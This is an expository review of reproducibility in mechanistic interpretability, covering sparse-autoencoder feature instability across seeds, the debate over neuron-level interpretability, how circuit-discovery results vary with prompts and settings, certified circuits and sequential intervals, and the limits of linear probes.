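If SAEs found the network's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. Their first two SAEs had about 33,000 entries each and were trained on activations from one MLP block of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

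The entries of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the entries of the two SAEs one-to-one, making the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this twice, once with the directions each SAE uses to detect features and once with those it uses to rebuild the activations. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

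By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP block of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. The researchers could have chosen a cutoff other than 0.7, but most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar.

Training SAEs with more seeds only slowly reduced the proportion of entries found in just one SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs had a smaller proportion of entries in common, and longer training increased that proportion. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred across seeds in GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this kind of penalty are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

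Some of the unshared entries were also interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each entry and scored how well the description picked out texts on which the entry was active. Shared entries scored higher on average, but one unshared entry, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest entry in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was described as responding to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

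### What the unstable features have in common

A feature found by one SAE can fail to reappear in a second for two reasons. The second SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have covered the same part with different directions. For example, in three dimensions, one SAE could use the coordinate axes and another the mutually perpendicular directions (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.7.

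Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in trained SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because it comes from a different model and a looser test, which compares only the directions used to rebuild the activations.

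Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The team called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their machine-written descriptions more often concerned surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of these descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

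Unstable features also mattered less. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers fed those activations back into it.

As a group, though, the unstable features were far from random. They occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of the available effective dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features, and the space they spanned in one SAE closely fitted the unstable features of another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. In an artificial dataset with known features packed into a few dimensions, SAEs recovered the space those features spanned but not the individual features.

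An unstable feature can be evidence that the model represents something in a region of the activation space, even when the name given to the feature's direction is arbitrary. But the regions are wide, and we learn little about what a direction means from knowing that it lies somewhere in 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

### Making the features more stable

Sparse coding theory gives conditions under which the answer is unique. Suppose two sets of strengths, z and z′, each have at most k non-zero entries and rebuild the same activation exactly from a list of directions, D. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If no direction in any set of 2k from the list can be made by combining the others, z must equal z′, so the list allows only one such sparse description of each activation. If the data also contain enough examples of enough different combinations of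 features, any other list that describes them exactly and equally sparsely must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

Real SAEs fall short of these conditions. They leave some reconstruction error, and nobody has established that the activations are truly sparse. The guarantee also fails when too many directions lie in a small subspace. Among any four directions in a three-dimensional subspace, for example, at least one is a linear combination of the others. Even if a unique best solution exists, training may not reach it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves.

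Limiting the size of the weights removes one ambiguity. Without a limit, an SAE could double the length of a direction and halve the strength of its activation, which would reduce the sparsity penalty without changing the rebuilt activations. Standard training prevents this by fixing each direction's length at 1, and penalising large weights also discourages it. But rotating a set of directions doesn't change their lengths, so a limit on size alone can't distinguish between the two sets in the three-dimensional example.

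Gerasimov and colleagues list several other attempts. One ties the directions to typical examples in the data, so they can drift less. Another orders the entries and requires the first few to give a rough reconstruction by themselves and each later group to improve it, so entries can no longer swap places freely. Training on text the model itself wrote also improved agreement between seeds.

Their remedy is to pool the features of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and start a new SAE from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and stayed competitive on a standard set of interpretability tests. SAEs built from the least repeatable features did much worse. A modest number of source SAEs was enough. However, further training moved some of the stable features towards less repeatable directions,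 which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method is also less suited to finding rare behaviour, because a filter that keeps what every run finds will tend to discard features that are seldom active.

Agreement between seeds is a fairly weak test. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can yield features with plausible descriptions, and SAEs with some parts left random can score well on evaluations. A feature can therefore be readable or repeatable without revealing much about what the network learned.

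### Going back to neurons

The hidden neurons of an MLP block need no second training run, so they don't depend on an SAE's random seed. They would be the obvious units to use if they were readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, which had seemed sparser, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

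In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that led them away from neurons as units of meaning. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Cammarata had helped to study years before. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In another well-known example, a circuit appeared to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict.

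Cammarata now interprets each of these differently. According to a summary of the essay's reception in *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the car circuit, Cammarata found that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, so the network could not have been storing the car there for later use. Cammarata attributes the mess in the last layer to flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made them look worse.

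This last claim is the easiest to test, and Cammarata tested it by retraining the network. With now-standard architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable, though the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. If a lack of room forced networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron, the smaller versions should have done so.

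The retraining shows that a network of this size can work without unreadable neurons, but it is weaker evidence about what the unreadable neurons in the original were doing. To study those, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, tracked its least readable neurons during training, and found that they gradually came to respond to related inputs, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. In one language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. But people are good at finding links after the fact, and a persuasive history for one neuron doesn't show how many arbitrary pairs of inputs could be linked just as naturally.

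The essay's main figure for modern language models comes from preliminary audits of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have large positive or large negative activations, and each sign is one pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

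Some of that difference may come from how researchers count. Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one concept. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one concept with offshoots or as three concepts. The essay offers the figure as a rough guide and reports that reviewers felt lost reading a draft that had no number.

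### Testing the claim about language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Goodfire published in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the selected experts' neurons and removed the rest. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

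The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they took part in. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. Grouping activations this way reflects the network's workings more closely than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another.

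AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that just said "American places" might pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with ones simulated, token by token, from the descriptions. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the real ones.

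Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so only the size and sign of its contribution can vary. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons tend to concern related things.

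That last finding bears on the sharpest criticism of Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* summarises reactions that *MIT Technology Review* gathered in October. In one, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure can be true even if Cammarata's 90 per cent is right, because the two numbers measure different things. Two successive layers of 10,000 neurons each have 100 million possible pairs of neurons between them. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know which pairs matter or how they work together to produce an answer. Hilton is right that there is a gap in researchers' understanding, but his figure is no more precise than Cammarata's, because there is no agreed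 way to measure the share of a model that people understand.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The essay describes itself in similar terms, as a working hypothesis, and Potts was speaking before the companion paper came out. That paper addresses some of his criticism with measurements on one model. Readable neurons would make one problem easier, because researchers could study the network without first training an SAE and wondering whether another seed would have given different features. But they would not by themselves explain how thousands of neurons combine. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much such combinations matter, and has said that some people took the claims too far.

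*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a team writing as inneratom-ai, examined the sparsity result in 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the rise in Goodfire's result. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number needed still went up, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

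| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The team also redid the count for the model Goodfire studied. The 7.8 per cent figure excluded an expert that is active for every token, which Goodfire had not touched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to stay within the budget to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The team had not yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's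 model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The study shows that a small percentage of a model's neurons can still be too many for a simple explanation. An explanation that names 286,000 neurons for one token is too long for a person to read, even if every neuron has a clear function. The results don't show that any individual neuron is unreadable. Part of the increase may come from the budget, since larger models usually start with a lower loss, and 2.9 per cent of a lower loss is a stricter limit.

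It also leaves the 90 per cent untested, and inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to check it. The choice of texts will matter in that study, because a neuron might have one role on ordinary web pages and another on more unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which documents Goodfire's results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safety rules, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

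## How far findings change with data, settings and chance

The choice of texts affects which circuits researchers find as well as how they label neurons, because a search for a circuit relies on a limited set of prompts and a list of settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that such a search is a statistical estimate, like a poll, and that researchers should report how much the result would change if they repeated the search.

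### From a set of prompts to a circuit

Indirect object identification is a much-studied task that uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A typical search for the circuit that performs this task has five steps, and researchers can make different choices at each one.

Researchers start by choosing a few hundred or a few thousand sentences as prompts to represent all sentences of a given kind. Another sample would contain different names, places and wordings.

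Researchers then make a corrupted version of each prompt for comparison. They might swap the names, change the sentence template or add random noise to the numbers that represent the words. Each option removes different information, so the choice can change which parts of the network look important.

Next, they score each connection between the network's components by how much some output measure changes when the connection carries its value from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. For example, if the model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.0 points on the clean prompt and by 1.8 after the replacement, the connection scores −1.2. Exact scores require a separate run for every connection and prompt, and even GPT-2 small, a small language model, has 32,491 connections by one count. Most researchers therefore use an approximation such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies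 the change in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

The fourth step is to combine each connection's scores across prompts, usually by taking the mean or median, and keep only the highest-scoring connections. Researchers might keep the top 200, or all those above a cutoff.

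Finally, they measure faithfulness. They run the network with the circuit's connections free to respond to the clean prompt and all the others fixed at their corrupted values. A common score is

faithfulness = (change in output produced by the circuit) / (change produced by the full network),

where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and 1 is a perfect score. The result depends on which connections count as part of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, letting each selected component use all its outgoing connections, and not only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

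Faithfulness also varies when the circuit and settings stay the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures this by drawing many pairs of random resamples from the same 200 test prompts and comparing a circuit's scores within each pair. In a typical case, the two scores differed by more than 5.6 percentage points in one pair out of 20. A three-point gap between two circuits on a test set of that size may therefore be noise.

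The threshold can turn small errors in the scores into large differences between circuits. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the typical error to about 5 per cent of the mean, which is still too large to determine whether a connection with a true score of 0.50 ranks above one with 0.49. EAP scores varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

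### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose circuit A contains the connections 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→6, and circuit B contains 1→2, 2→3, 3→5 and 5→6. They share two of their six distinct connections, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, although each circuit shares half its connections with the other. A difference in size can also lower the overlap. If B contained all four of A's connections and 12 more, the overlap would be only 4/16, or 0.25.

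A high overlap can also result from how the software breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two networks trained to predict steps in formal proofs, one of them with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero. For each network, they picked the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the most connections in the extracted circuits. The two sets had an overlap of 0.666. But many heads were tied, and the code ranked tied heads by the order it listed them in, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

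They also repeated the search on a single network and got overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections. For the sparse network, random selections of the same size overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap there is weak evidence that the search gives consistent results.

### Repeating the search with other prompts and settings

Méloux and colleagues repeated EAP-IG searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and completing a date range with a later year. In one test, they used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, to create new datasets of the same size. In other tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Circuit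 error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample leaves out over a third of the original prompts on average. The rows also cover slightly different tasks, since the team did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

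Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the date task, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. When the researchers changed how they combined the scores and what they replaced the activations with, they got a circuit of 10 connections. The overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. Yet the two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, so neither was clearly more faithful.

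On the other two tasks, every setting the team tried on this model gave a circuit that disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of prompts. Circuits this poor would be expected to differ from one another, so their instability doesn't mean much. The study also tested only the EAP family of methods, although Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cutoff has the same problem.

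Circuits found by repeated searches can differ in their connections and still work in much the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports searches on five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in the prompt, using either rare or common words. When the search was repeated with new prompts of the same kind, the average overlap between circuits was 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. Switching between rare and common words lowered it by only another 0.01 to 0.03. Connections found for only one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81 to 97 per cent as much as with that one, so they were not specialised. Keeping the connections chosen by most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

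### Samples, wording and single inputs

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variance that have different causes.

Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to the way EAP-IG scores connections. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the shift from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, then stays at 1. The slope of the output with respect to the activation is 1 during the rise and 5 afterward. The activation's real contribution is 1, because the steeper slope applies only after the activation has stopped changing. With one measurement at the start of each half, EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope of 3 and gets 3. The team's method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change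 in that half, so it gets 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP's scoring rule ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG's rule can misrank them. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Better estimation can therefore remove some of this variance.

Variance from rephrasing prompts is harder to remove, because it seems to come from the network itself. When the team identified a circuit for each prompt separately, prompts with the same template had similar circuits. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues may have seen a milder effect because they compared circuits built from whole datasets, which can average such groups together. If a model uses a different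 circuit for each type of sentence, a larger mixed sample gives a more precise estimate of the average circuit, but the model may never use that circuit.

A circuit can be faithful on average but score badly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's, and they measure unfaithfulness as its distance from 1. Suppose the model's output changes by 4.0 on one prompt and the circuit's by 4.2. The unfaithfulness is 0.05. On another prompt, the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The gap is again 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is 20, which is 400 times worse, because the model's change is such a small denominator.

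The team found this pattern in real circuits. Even when the researchers searched for a circuit on a single prompt, its score on that prompt could be as bad as 20, so averaging across prompts was not the cause. The worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model barely reacted, while the absolute gap tended to be larger on prompts where it reacted strongly.

Tiny denominators explain only part of the extreme scores. On prompts with a weak reaction, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, but the minor ones contribute nearly as much as usual, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of what drives the output. Because dividing by a tiny number inflates the score, an extreme score need not mean the circuit has failed badly. Small gaps still matter in borderline cases, where the model is almost undecided and a gap of 0.2 could change its answer.

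### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Pravin Mahale tested how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices when the model and task stay the same. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind indirect object identification and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the type of corruption, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed used to select them. Every option came from published software.

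The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each claim stated whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

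Two claims picked at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1 per cent of all claims, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", made up 28.5 per cent. The median overlap between circuits was 4 per cent. The mean overlap was 14 per cent, about 45 times that expected by chance for two circuits of the median size, 200 connections.

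Mahale then calculated how often claims would still differ if all analysts agreed on one of the choices.

| Choice that analysts agree on | Pairs of claims that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

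The seed made almost no difference here, so an analyst who only repeated the search on new prompts would have missed nearly all the disagreement. But the claims are coarse, so many connections could change without changing a circuit's classification from "early" to "late".

Differences in circuit size explain much of the main result. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1 per cent, and the program will give the two different descriptions. Among circuits of equal size, claims differed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches did find something real about the network. But claims about equal-sized circuits still differed 27.1 per cent of the time when they gave only the layers, not the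 size.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits did the same job. Two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right or wrong about 60 per cent of the time, hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce. The copying circuits above, by contrast, were interchangeable, perhaps because those searches changed the inputs and kept the method fixed. Mahale's smallest circuits were also right only about half the time, so many of them may not have captured the behaviour at all.

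The study covers one small model and one task. More than half the combinations produced no claim. These losses were uneven, and one of the four metrics supplied 52 per cent of the remaining circuits. The 73.2 per cent figure describes this set of options and is not an error rate for circuit research in general.

### Keeping what recurs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search and report how much the results vary. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would need to share about 89 connections to reach 0.8. The cutoff is a convention and doesn't guarantee that a circuit will be stable on new data, but many of the circuits in their own study would have fallen below it.

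Researchers can also use the bootstrap to filter connections. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1 per cent of GPT-2's connections on indirect object identification switched between helping and hurting performance across ten samples. They kept only connections whose scores stayed clearly positive or clearly negative. On validation data, this improved a measure of circuit performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them it worsened a measure of how closely the circuits matched the full model. The filter's 95 per cent interval narrows as researchers draw more bootstrap samples, even without new prompts, so it gives less than 95 per cent confidence about the true scores.

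*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the settings instead of the prompts. It applies several pruning thresholds to one graph of scored connections and keeps the connections that survive all of them. If the thresholds simply ran from strict to lenient, the result would just be the strictest circuit, as happened on all 50 test prompts for one model. Parekh then combined strict thresholds for components with lenient ones for connections, and the reverse. Parekh notes that the resulting stability scores carry no formal guarantee about the rate of false findings. The scores also cover only the thresholds tried, not the choice of metric, which mattered most in Mahale's study.

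### Guarantees against changes to the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee. They start with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and run a circuit search, which can be of any kind, 1,000 times. Before each run, they randomly delete examples, each with the same fixed probability (60 per cent in their main image experiments). A component enters the circuit if more than 95 per cent of runs select it, and stays out if more than 95 per cent reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component is also left out. A statistical correction allows for the limited number of runs.

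The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone adds one photograph to the set. In 60 per cent of runs, the method deletes it again, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The new photograph can therefore affect at most 40 per cent of runs, so a component with more than 95 per cent support keeps more than 55 per cent, which is still a majority. In general, with deletion probability p and a required support of t, the majority survives any r additions, removals or substitutions as long as

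pʳ ≥ 1.5 − t.

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, r is 1, so the main image results are guaranteed against only a single change. A guarantee against 59 changes at the same level of support would require deleting about 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same, which the calculation doesn't quite support. For example, a search might select some component only when one particular photograph is absent. On a dataset without the photograph, every run selects the component. Adding the photograph reduces that to 60 per cent of runs, and the method abstains. Most runs still select the component, but it is no longer in the certified circuit.

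The method produced smaller circuits that did well on the team's tests. On GPT-2, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on indirect object identification with 58 per cent fewer connections. On the standard ImageNet photographs, they reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. But a circuit is meant to explain the full network, so beating its accuracy is a doubtful achievement. The team also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that gave the same answer to every picture would score 100 per cent if that answer was its own class.

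### Intervals for analysts who keep checking

Even with a fixed circuit, researchers can reach a wrong conclusion if they watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once, but each extra look adds another chance of error.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at every look at the data. One version divides the 5 per cent chance of error among all possible looks, with about 3.0 per cent for the first, 0.8 for the second, 0.3 for the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. This makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 tests of a score between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.07 either way, compared with 0.03 for the equivalent interval with a single look.

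A version based on betting gives a much narrower range for the true average when the scores vary little. For each possible value of that average, the method simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out any value against which the gambler reaches 20. Asiaee restored the activations of a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification while GPT-2 processed corrupted prompts, and used the method to test how much of the model's normal behaviour returned. The betting version needed 102 tests to establish that the average recovery was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

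Analysts may also test more of the interventions they expect to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. The guarantee applies only to the stated mix of inputs and interventions. One simplified model of a network that reads handwritten digits agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time when each internal value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

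### Stable results with more than one explanation

None of these remedies removes non-identifiability. In Asiaee's own results, a circuit of only three heads also passed the 90 per cent mark, after 110 tests. The intervals show that both circuits score well, but not which one describes the mechanism. Asiaee says that the method addresses how to estimate a chosen quantity, not whether that quantity captures the right causal structure. Méloux and colleagues consider unstable circuits consistent with non-identifiability but not proof of it, because small samples and rough approximations can also make circuits unstable.

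The earlier network with two copies of its input, U and V, shows that stability can depend on an irrelevant detail. Suppose a search looks for the smallest circuit that gives the right outputs, and its code breaks ties by choosing whichever unit comes first in a list. The search will report U for every bootstrap sample, so the overlap will be 1. Every vote in *Certified Circuits* will go to U, and Asiaee's interval will narrow towards perfect accuracy. If the programmer reverses the list, V will get the same results. If the code breaks ties at random, each unit will get about half the votes, and *Certified Circuits* will abstain on both and return an empty circuit.

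## Whether information that can be read out is actually used

A finding can hold under every change of sample, setting and seed even if the network never uses the information it describes. Probes carry this risk because they measure only what the activations contain.

### What a probe measures

To train a probe for the tone of film reviews, researchers run the network on labelled reviews and record its activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability that the review is positive:

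p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on reviews they left out of training.

High probe accuracy shows that the layer contains enough information to predict the tone, at least for similar reviews, but it does not show that later layers use that information. In the parasite-feature example, a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the unconnected neuron, even though that neuron cannot affect the model's output.

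*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the decision to refuse. If changing the activations changes the refusals, that supports a causal claim, but only for the kinds of prompts and changes tested.

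The features that raise a probe's score can be almost entirely separate from those that determine the model's output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, where a model might safely continue the report with "removed". They used a sparse approximation of the MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B to trace which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. The next word changed every time when they removed the features that contributed only to it, and the probe's average score was still 101.8.

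The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. The test also measured only the next word, so the model might still use the information about toxicity later in its answer.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the false result in the dead salmon study. It should also remove the weak correlations between the random BERT model's activations and the tone of film reviews.

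Even after the correction, the probe can predict tone from a random network. This is probably because random weights still treat the same word consistently. A review's average activations then carry traces of its words, and a probe can learn to associate "dreadful" with negative reviews. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for judging what BERT learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with randomised ones instead. The test has four steps:

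1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy at one layer, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Build B networks with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each of them, including training a new probe.
4. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one. If the count is k, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The formula comes from ranking the networks. If the trained network were another random network, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With B = 20 random networks, there are 21 networks including the trained one, so the trained one would come first by luck 1 time in 21. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer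 significant.

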